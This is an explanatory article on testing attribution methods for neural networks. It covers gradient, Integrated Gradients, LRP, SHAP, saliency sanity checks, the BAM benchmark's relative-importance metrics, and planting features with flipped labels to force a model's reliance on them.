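# Testing explanation methods against known ground truth: relative feature importance, planted features and security systems

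## What attribution methods claim and why they are hard to check

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to one of the model's outputs. Someone who wants to know why an image classifier labelled a photograph "dog", or why a malware detector flagged a phone app, can run such a method and see which pixels or app permissions scored highest. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade or so, but the methods are hard to check because nobody has the correct scores for a trained neural network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), states that no ground-truth attribution exists. Ground truth here means knowledge of which features matter, obtained independently of the method under test. To get some, researchers have to build situations in which they know part of the answer beforehand.

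A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and returns a number. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel or the presence of one word. A classifier returns one number per class, and an attribution method explains one of them, usually the one for the class the model chose. The method returns $d$ scores, one per feature. These scores form an attribution map when arranged in the shape of the input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual way to draw one, as a heatmap with red where a feature raised the output and blue where it lowered it.

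### How the common methods work

The simplest method is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. A common version, called a saliency map, takes the gradient's absolute value. The gradient can mislead because it describes the function only very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

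Gradient times input multiplies the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$ by the feature's value $x_i$. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that this multiplication implicitly compares the feature's value with zero, since a feature with a value near zero gets a score near zero however steep the slope.

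That comparison point has a name. The baseline is the reference input that stands for the absence of features. Often it is all zeros, which for a photograph means a black image, but people also use the average of the training data or a blurred copy of the input. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, makes the baseline $x'$ explicit. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

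$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(p(t)\big)\, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$, and $p(t)$ is a point on the line from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the flattened function, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

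Other methods work backwards through the layers of a network. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that let positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient, but also sets negative gradients to zero whenever the backward calculation passes through a ReLU. Grad-CAM, from the paper *Grad-CAM* (2016), applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each grid $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid. The map is the weighted sum with negative values set to zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. It is coarse, and software has to stretch it to the size of the image.

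*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit splits its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same at every layer and the input scores sum to $f(x)$. Variants differ in the splitting rule. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common variant equals gradient times input whenever ReLUs are the network's only nonlinear units, so a comparison table can list the same method under two names.

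LIME and SHAP don't need access to the network's internals. LIME switches off random groups of features, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the features' scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how this works for images: the features are patches of neighbouring pixels, and switching a patch off means filling it with an average of its surroundings.

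SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let the features join one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output at the moment it joins. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

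Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ sets of features, which is about a million sets for twenty features, so SHAP usually relies on sampling. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) calls methods of this kind black-box. It calls methods that need the network's internal parameters, such as the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, white-box.

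### "Importance" is ambiguous even in a model anyone can read

Suppose a model computes $f = 2a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, so its output is 6. We know the whole model, but it is still unclear which feature matters more.

The gradient is $(2, 1)$, so a small increase in $a$ moves the output twice as much as the same increase in $b$, and $a$ ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies these constant slopes by the inputs' distances from the baseline, 1 and 4. This gives $(2, 4)$, so $b$ ranks first. The Shapley values are also $(2, 4)$, because $a$ adds 2 and $b$ adds 4 regardless of which joins first.

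Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. The gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, and the other two methods measure how much of the 6 came from each input. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with two investments. Suppose capital in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The next dollar should go into the second, but the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

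Confusing the two readings can lead to practical mistakes. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) contains a small case that amounts to $f = x_1 - x_2$ at the point $(1, -1)$. Each feature contributes $+1$, and Integrated Gradients correctly gives $(1, 1)$. A scientist who took that as the direction in which to change the inputs would raise both by the same amount and leave the output unchanged. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no method that gives one score per feature can satisfy even weak versions of both readings.

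Measuring contribution is still ambiguous, because a contribution is always relative to a baseline. Moving the baseline for $2a + b$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$, perhaps because 3 is a typical value of $b$, changes the Integrated Gradients result to $(2, 1)$, so $a$ ranks first again. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where a zero baseline splits the credit evenly and a baseline of $(1, 0)$ assigns all of it to $x_2$.

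Two methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give each feature one half because the output stays at zero until both features have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

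Such disagreement is common on real models. Sarpong and Commey report that, across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this disagreement certainly arises because the methods measure different things, and some may be error, but the correlation alone cannot separate the two. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline do all give zero to a feature that the function does not depend on at all. A fair test is much easier to build around a feature known to matter little or not at all than around the exact share that an important feature should receive.

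### A map that looks right may have little to do with the model

Without correct scores to compare against, people have often judged saliency maps by eye. If a classifier labels an image "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the method seems to work. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is weak evidence. It compared maps from several standard methods with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

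They then took trained image networks and overwrote the weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output end. A map that explains what a network has learned ought to change once the learning is gone. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same however much of the network the experimenters had wrecked. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between: the signs of their scores lost all relation to the original almost at once, yet the shape of the bird remained visible, because both methods multiply by the input and so carry its outlines into the map. Networks trained on shuffled labels gave a similar result. Such a network can only memorise, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing, but an analyst could still have taken its Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate explanations. (A method that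 passes these checks has cleared a low bar. Its maps depend on the model, which does not mean that they highlight the right features.)

A map can also look wrong when it is right. When a map of a dog photograph highlights the grass, the method may have erred, or the model may have relied on the grass. Sundararajan and colleagues report that their method, applied to a picture of a cabbage butterfly, also highlighted the leaf underneath. A test that scores maps on whether they stay inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly would count the leaf as an error, though a network might well use leaves to recognise butterflies.

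Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what a knowledgeable person considers relevant. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human-provided labels can't measure faithfulness either, because they record what a model should use rather than what it did use.

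Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

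An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, because readers have no reason to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) adds the example of consumer credit. US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the principal reasons on which the decision was actually based.

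Faithfulness has no agreed measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any one of three existing measures can contradict the other two about which of two explanations is more faithful. They trace this to choices that the general definition leaves open, such as which altered inputs to compare. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because every test relies on a proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, since an explanation simplifies the model and so always fails on some input. It is more useful to know to what extent, and on which tasks, a method is faithful enough.

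### Two kinds of error, and the trouble with altered inputs

When a tester knows something about the truth, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of error. A false positive is a high score for a feature that does not matter, or that matters less than the score implies. A false negative is a low score for a feature that matters. If the inputs include a third feature $c$ that does not appear in the formula $2a + b$, any sizeable score for $c$ is a false positive. Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules can produce this kind of error. The zero gradient on the flattened function is a false negative if the scores are supposed to show contributions, but it is correct if they are supposed to show sensitivity to small changes.

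A family of tests checks whether a feature matters by deleting it and measuring the change in the model's output. But an image with a grey hole in it may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model was trained on. The score may then drop because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. This problem also occurs outside images. If two features are always equal in the training data, switching one of them off creates an input unlike any in that data. Several attribution methods also query the model on such inputs. LIME and SHAP do so whenever they switch features off, and Integrated Gradients may do so along the path from a black image to the real one.

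Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of mixed up three things: side effects of altering the data, a model that behaves badly, and a method that explains it badly. They gave up on such tests and argued from axioms instead. Other researchers have tried to arrange matters so that part of the answer is known in advance, in these ways:

- Train two models on the same images with different labels, so that an object matters more to one model than to the other.
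- Plant a feature in the training data and confirm that the model has come to rely on it.
- Write the model by hand, or generate the data from a known rule, so that the important features follow by calculation.
- Use security cases in which analysts have documented the attack or the flaw, which establishes what matters to the outcome, though not necessarily to the model.
- Plant a feature and see whether people who have not been told what it is can find it from the explanations.

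## Comparing models and images with known relative importance

Nobody can work out what share of a trained network's output is due to the dog in a photograph. It is much easier to make a dog matter more to one network than to another, and then see whether an attribution method's scores reflect the difference. Yang and Kim built their 2019 benchmark, BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), on this idea. It relies on relative feature importance, the knowledge that a feature matters more to one model, or in one image, than in another. How much it matters in either can stay unknown. (König and colleagues use the same phrase for a different quantity, the importance of a feature once a chosen set of other features is already available.)

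### One set of images, two sets of labels

Yang and Kim cut objects out of photographs in MSCOCO, a collection that includes outlines of the objects, and pasted them into scenes from another collection, MiniPlaces. They used ten kinds of object, such as backpacks, birds and dogs, and ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields. They made 100,000 images, 1,000 for each pairing of object and scene. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image, placed it at random, and left out any scene that already contained one of the ten kinds of object.

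Every image has two correct labels, for example "dog" and "bamboo forest". Yang and Kim trained two copies of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, both pretrained on ordinary photographs. One copy, $f_o$, learned to name the object, and the other, $f_s$, learned to name the scene. The dog determines the answer for $f_o$, but for $f_s$ it is a common feature, meaning one that appears in every class. Dogs appear as often in bedrooms as in corn fields, so they don't help $f_s$ distinguish the two. An attribution method that scores the dog equally in both networks fails to reflect this difference.

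Yang and Kim controlled the dog's importance more finely in a second series of ten networks. All ten learned scene labels, but they differed in $k$, the share of scene classes whose images contain a dog. The dog should matter less as $k$ rises. At $k = 0.1$, only the bamboo forest images contain dogs, so a dog identifies the scene. At $k = 0.3$, a dog narrows the ten possible scenes to three, and at $k = 1.0$ it gives no information about the scene. Each network had its own set of 10,000 images.

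### Checking that the importance really differs

Networks trained on different labels probably rely on different parts of the image, but Yang and Kim also checked this by deleting either the object or the scene from test images. With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Test images | Accuracy of object network $f_o$ | Accuracy of scene network $f_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
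| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

This is a removal test, so the objection about unfamiliar images applies to it, but with less force than usual. The experimenters chose what to delete, so no attribution method influenced the check. Removing an object restored the original scenery, which left an ordinary photograph. The images with grey backgrounds are unfamiliar, but the object network's accuracy on them did not fall, so there is no drop for unfamiliarity to explain. The scene network's accuracy did fall to chance, but this was unavoidable because those images contained no scene.

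Much of the conclusion follows even without the deletions. Each object appears equally often in each scene, so the background carries no information about the object label. A network that identifies the object correctly 91.1% of the time must therefore be relying on the object itself.

The object does affect the scene network. When it was removed, confidence in the correct scene rose for most images that the network had classified correctly (86.7% in the paper's text, 79.5% in its table), perhaps because the object had been hiding useful scenery. Yang and Kim need only claim that the object matters less to $f_s$ than to $f_o$, and less to $f_s$ than the scenery it covers.

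The dog series provides weaker evidence. Yang and Kim removed the dog from test images of bamboo forests, the one class that had dogs in every version, and report that the loss of accuracy generally shrinks as $k$ increases. But the loss seems to shrink abruptly rather than gradually. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points for every $k$ up to 0.6, and changed by two points at most from 0.7 upwards. They held out a tenth of the images for testing, which would leave only about 100 bamboo forest images per network, too few to distinguish a loss of 15 points from one of 20. The series therefore establishes that the dog matters to six of the networks and barely matters to the other four, but not that it has ten different degrees of importance.

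### Three metrics

All three metrics start from the average score that a map gives to a region $c$, such as the pixels of the pasted dog. Yang and Kim keep only positive scores and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. Let $e_i$ be the rescaled score of pixel $i$, and let $I_i$ be 1 inside the region and 0 outside it:

$$g_c(f, x) = \frac{\sum_i e_i(f,x)\, I_i}{\sum_i I_i}, \qquad G_c(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} g_c(f, x)$$

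The first quantity describes one image, and the second averages it over a set $X$ of images. The average includes only correctly classified images, so that a network's mistakes don't count against the attribution method.

One might simply want $G_c$ to be low for an object that does not matter. But a useless method that scores everything zero would then look perfect. The model contrast score (MCS) instead subtracts the object's average in the network that needs it less, $f_2$, from its average in the network that needs it more, $f_1$:

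$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_1, X) - G_c(f_2, X)$$

In an invented example, a dog covers four pixels that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the object network's map, so $g_c = 0.6$. In a second image $g_c$ is 0.7, which makes $G_c = 0.65$. If the scene network's maps give $g_c$ values of 0.25 and 0.35 for the same two images, its $G_c$ is 0.30. The MCS is then $0.65 - 0.30 = 0.35$, compared with 0 for the useless method.

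The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene network and compares two versions of each image, one with the pasted object and one without. The region is the same in both. The object matters less than the scenery behind it, so the region's score should be lower when the object is there:

$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[\,g_c(f_s, x_{\text{with}}) < g_c(f_s, x_{\text{without}})\,\big]$$

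The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the region scores 0.20, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.30 in five images with the object, and 0.35, 0.30, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.28 without it. The first, third and fourth images satisfy the condition, so the IDR is 60%. Yang and Kim treat the other 40% as the rate of false positives. This is a little harsh, because even a perfect method might score below 100%. Removing the object did not raise confidence in every image, and in some images the object may matter as much as what it hides.

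The input independence rate (IIR) needs no special dataset, only a model whose gradients the tester can compute. The tester looks for a patch $\delta$ that is plainly visible but leaves the outputs for all classes almost unchanged, by minimising

$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert_2 - \eta\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 + R(\delta)$$

The first term keeps the outputs close to their original values. The second favours a large patch, since otherwise the best solution would be no patch. The third, $R$, keeps pixel values within the valid range and confines the changes to one region. Yang and Kim started the search from the pixels of a dog and allowed only small changes to them, so the result still looked like a dog. In one example the outputs changed by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. If a map highlights such a dog, people will easily believe that the dog mattered.

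IIR is the share of images in which the patch changes the region's score by less than a fraction $t$. Write $s_x$ for the region's score in image $x$ without the patch, and $s'_x$ for its score with the patch:

$$\mathrm{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[\,|s'_x - s_x| < t\, s_x\,\big]$$

They set $t$ at 10% because they judged by eye that larger changes are visible in the maps. If four invented scores go from 0.40 to 0.43, 0.20 to 0.25, 0.50 to 0.46 and 0.30 to 0.60, they change by 7.5%, 25%, 8% and 100%. Two of the four changes are under the threshold, so the IIR is 50%.

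### The results in 2019

Yang and Kim tested the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. They also tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 that does not score pixels.

TCAV measures how a class score responds to a concept that the user picks, such as "dog". The user collects images with and without dogs and records their activations in one layer of the network. A linear classifier is trained to separate the two groups of activations. The concept's vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the dog side. Let $a(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, and $h$ the function that turns them into the class score. If $\nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$ is positive, moving the activations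 slightly towards "dog" would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which this value is positive. Yang and Kim used 100 images with the concept and 100 without, discarded layers that failed a significance test, and averaged the scores from the remaining layers.

TCAV had the highest contrast between the object network and the scene network, with Grad-CAM just behind it and SmoothGrad third. The methods ranked similarly on the dog series. As $k$ rose, the scores of TCAV and Grad-CAM closely followed the loss of accuracy, while those of the other methods changed much less. In the Guided Backpropagation maps, the dog's outline stayed visible at every $k$.

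Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on IDR, meaning they produced the fewest false positives. Unlike these two, most of the methods did poorly on IIR. In over 80% of the images, they gave the region a much higher score after the dog appeared, although the network's output had hardly changed. TCAV has no score on either metric because it describes a class of images rather than a single image.

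According to Yang and Kim, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fail partly because they multiply by pixel values, which can give a conspicuous patch a high score even if the network doesn't use it. They question the common practice of multiplying maps by the image to make them easier to read.

For Integrated Gradients, though, the IIR result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because a patch can leave the output unchanged even when its individual pixels affect it. Suppose one pixel of the patch adds 0.5 to the output and another subtracts 0.5. A map with both numbers would be accurate, and its total would not change, as completeness requires. BAM drops the negative score, so only the 0.5 remains and the region seems to have become more important. A search for patches that leave the output unchanged could well find patches whose effects cancel in this way. It is unclear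 how many of the failures have this cause, since the published metric uses only positive scores.

The plain gradient did well on IDR and IIR but poorly on MCS. It does not multiply by the input, so the dog's bright or dark pixels have no direct effect on its scores, which helps on both IDR and IIR. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the metrics are calculated, since IDR counts the direction of a difference and MCS measures its size. If the region averages 0.09 with the dog and 0.11 without it in nine images out of ten (invented numbers again), the IDR is an excellent 90%. If the dog averages 0.12 in the object network and 0.09 in the scene network, the MCS is only 0.03. Gradient maps tend to produce small differences like these because they are speckled, with a few bright pixels among many dim ones, and an average over thousands of pixels barely changes. SmoothGrad removes much of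 the speckle, and its MCS was indeed higher.

Noise can even raise a method's IIR. A method that gave each pixel an independent random score between 0 and 1 would get an IIR of almost 100%, because two averages of such scores over a region of 5,000 pixels typically differ by about 1%, far below the 10% threshold. IDR and MCS guard against this, since the same method would score only about 50% on IDR and about zero on MCS. Yang and Kim describe their three metrics as complementary, and IIR alone can be misleading.

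### When the second model has random weights

BAM compares two networks that have learned different things. A year earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had tested the limiting case, in which the second network has learned nothing. They overwrote a trained network's weights with random values, and the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same. This randomisation test is simpler than BAM because it needs no new images or second round of training, but it provides less information. It specifies only that the map should change, whereas BAM specifies where a score should be higher and in which network.

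It is hard to say how much the map should change, because a network with random weights still responds to the structure of an image. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a tiny network that applies one 3-by-3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout an even patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. Even random filters can therefore produce maps that trace outlines.

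Whether a method passes also depends on how one measures change. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. But on one of their measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns in small patches of two maps, Grad-CAM's maps were among the least changed. Its scores were close to those of Guided Backpropagation, which fails.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' choice of images confounded the results. The images were handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and ImageNet photographs. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond most strongly in the same place as a trained one. The two maps then look alike even if the attribution method is working properly. ImageNet photographs usually have one centred object, so they may have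 the same problem.

In causal terms, the task affects both the trained model and the images on which people compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to average over several tasks. With $S(x; M)$ for the map of image $x$ under model $M$, $M_t$ for a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ for a random one, the effect of the model on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

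The original test used only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones for which a trained network has to use parts of the image that a random network would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they drew an extra shape next to some digits and trained one network to identify the shape and a second to identify the digit, each to 99% accuracy. A third task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

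Guided Backpropagation passed these last two tasks, which are very close to BAM. Its maps, like the plain gradient's, differed from those of a random network and highlighted the right object. In BAM, however, Guided Backpropagation hardly reacted to a change in what mattered. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without reporting an average score, and they place objects side by side, while BAM puts an object on top of the scene. Their examples show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it does so reliably.

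Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more reasons for caution. One is that noise wins. SSIM multiplies two factors. The first compares the average scores of two patches $A$ and $B$, one from each map, and the second compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + \varepsilon}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + \varepsilon}$$

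Here cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two patches have their high scores in the same places, var is the variance, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the second factor. The maps then count as completely changed, which is the best result a method can get. Gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so gradient methods have an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the model.

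The other reason is that randomising a network from the output end leaves much of it working. The network is then $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map should score that pixel near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, an older image network, and found that LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and gave little relevance to the surface of a lake.

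Strong activations also tend to stay dominant under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for a single unit that receives a strong group of inputs and a weak group. If both groups have the same number of inputs and the strong inputs are at least five times as large as the weak ones, the weak group has at most about a 6% chance of making the larger positive contribution. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer, even the outputs are partly preserved. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the thousand classes still correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong about the network.

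Binder and colleagues accept the original idea that an explanation should depend on the model. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

Repaired versions of the test bear this out. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which takes away some of the advantage of noise. The gradient methods did worse, and Guided Backpropagation hardly moved. They also tried a version that doesn't compare maps with each other. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of each map, roughly how disordered its scores are, before and after randomising the whole network:

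$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map from the random network. A faithful map should become more disordered when the network is random, because there is nothing left to explain. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods on this measure, reversing the 2018 result. No method was best across all the networks and datasets. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of LRP ranked below random scores by small margins.

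As a yes-or-no check, the test now rules out very few methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that backpropagates the gradient unmodified reacts to randomisation. In experiments by Hedström and colleagues, all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, reacted to some degree. Researchers still use the test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

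### How the scoring affects the ranking

BAM avoids several of these problems because both of its networks are trained and the direction of the expected change is clear. But its rankings depend on how it turns a map into a number.

Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 discards information. If every score in the scene network's map were a tenth of the corresponding score in the object network's map, the two maps would be identical after rescaling and the MCS would be zero, even though the original scores differed greatly. Rescaling also gives extreme pixels a lot of influence. If the dog averages 4 in a map whose scores run from 0 to 10, its rescaled average is 0.4, but if one stray pixel scores 40, that average falls to 0.1. Hedström and colleagues criticise this kind of rescaling in the randomisation test because the minimum and maximum vary almost arbitrarily from method to method. Yang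 and Kim reduced the influence of extreme pixels for some methods by capping scores at the 99th percentile before rescaling.

TCAV's first place is hard to interpret for a related reason. Its score is a fraction of images, which can easily be close to 0 or 1. The other methods average rescaled pixel scores, and that average rarely comes near 1. Subtracting one network's score from another's removes a constant offset between methods but not a difference in range, so a gap of 0.5 does not mean the same thing for TCAV as for Grad-CAM.

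Averaging over a region favours maps that fill it. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels and matters only to the object network, and two methods both give it zero in the scene network. In the object network, one method gives 0.8 to every pixel of the dog and gets an MCS of 0.8. The other gives 1.0 to the 20 pixels along the outline and zero to the rest, and gets 0.2, although both methods correctly identify which network uses the dog. Grad-CAM's coarse maps consist of smooth patches, and BAM's objects are large enough to cover several cells of Grad-CAM's grid. Yang and Kim report that the contrast scores were robust to the size and position of the objects, which suggests that large objects were not the only reason Grad-CAM did well, but a filled-in map still has an advantage over an outline.

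A recent benchmark gives some idea of how much a coarse map can gain from lenient scoring. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, using 1,000 photographs with exact outlines of the objects. They first counted how often a map's highest-scored pixel fell inside a rectangle around the object. Grad-CAM scored 98% on ResNet-50, but the rectangles were so large that a random pixel would have scored about 60%. They then measured the share of each map's total score inside the exact outline. Grad-CAM's share was 0.58, the same as for VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The plain gradient's share was 0.44, and a random map's would be 0.18. Across the eight networks, Grad-CAM beat VarGrad on three, tied on two and lost on three.

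Unlike BAM, these measures have to assume that the network relies on the object, so they are evidence about coarse maps and not about faithfulness. They also suggest that a ranking of methods on one network often doesn't hold on another. Nishankar and colleagues used the rectangles to rank the methods on different networks and found an average rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network. On one efficient kind of transformer, a type of network that became common in vision after 2020, Grad-CAM hit the rectangle only 55% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yang and Kim tested a single convolutional architecture, so their 2019 ranking is not a guide to which method to use on a current model.

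Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) say in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that BAM is limited because it compares models instead of measuring the quality of an explanation directly. The contrast score does compare models, but the other two metrics compare two images within one model. Without a comparison, the tester would need to know how much each feature in one image matters to one model, and BAM's photographs do not provide that.

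BAM also tests only for false positives. The scene network might rely on the bamboo stems and the colour of the light, but a method that missed the light would score just as well on IDR and IIR, because both metrics cover only the region of the pasted object. The contrast score does penalise a method that overlooks the object in the object network, but it also penalises one that highlights the object in the scene network, so a low score could come from either error. To detect missed features, a tester needs a network that is certain to rely on a particular feature and must know which feature it is.

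## Planting a feature that the model must use

If every photograph of one class has a watermark, a network can still ignore the watermark when the rest of the image is enough to tell the classes apart, and an attribution map that gives it no importance would then be correct. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) rules this out by reassigning labels at random until the original content of the images predicts them poorly or not at all, then adding a feature that predicts them well. A network that still classifies accurately must be using the added feature, so a map that misses it contains a false negative.

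For example, a cancer centre might print a small timestamp on the X-rays of its patients, who have cancer more often than those of a general hospital. A network trained on X-rays from both places may learn to look for the timestamp instead of the tumour. Developers use attribution methods to catch such mistakes. But if an attribution map does not highlight the timestamp, they cannot tell whether the network ignored it or the method missed it.

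### Why high accuracy proves reliance

In a two-class task, the experimenter keeps each image's label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, then adds a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A classifier that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$, even if it identifies every original class correctly. This ceiling is 80% at $r = 0.8$ and 50%, or chance, at $r = 0.5$. Any network whose expected accuracy exceeds $p^*$ must therefore be using information from the watermark.

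A network could also beat the ceiling by luck on a finite test set. For $N$ test images, the probability of reaching accuracy $p$ without the watermark is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

With 200 test images and a ceiling of 50%, the chance of reaching 95% is less than one in $10^{43}$.

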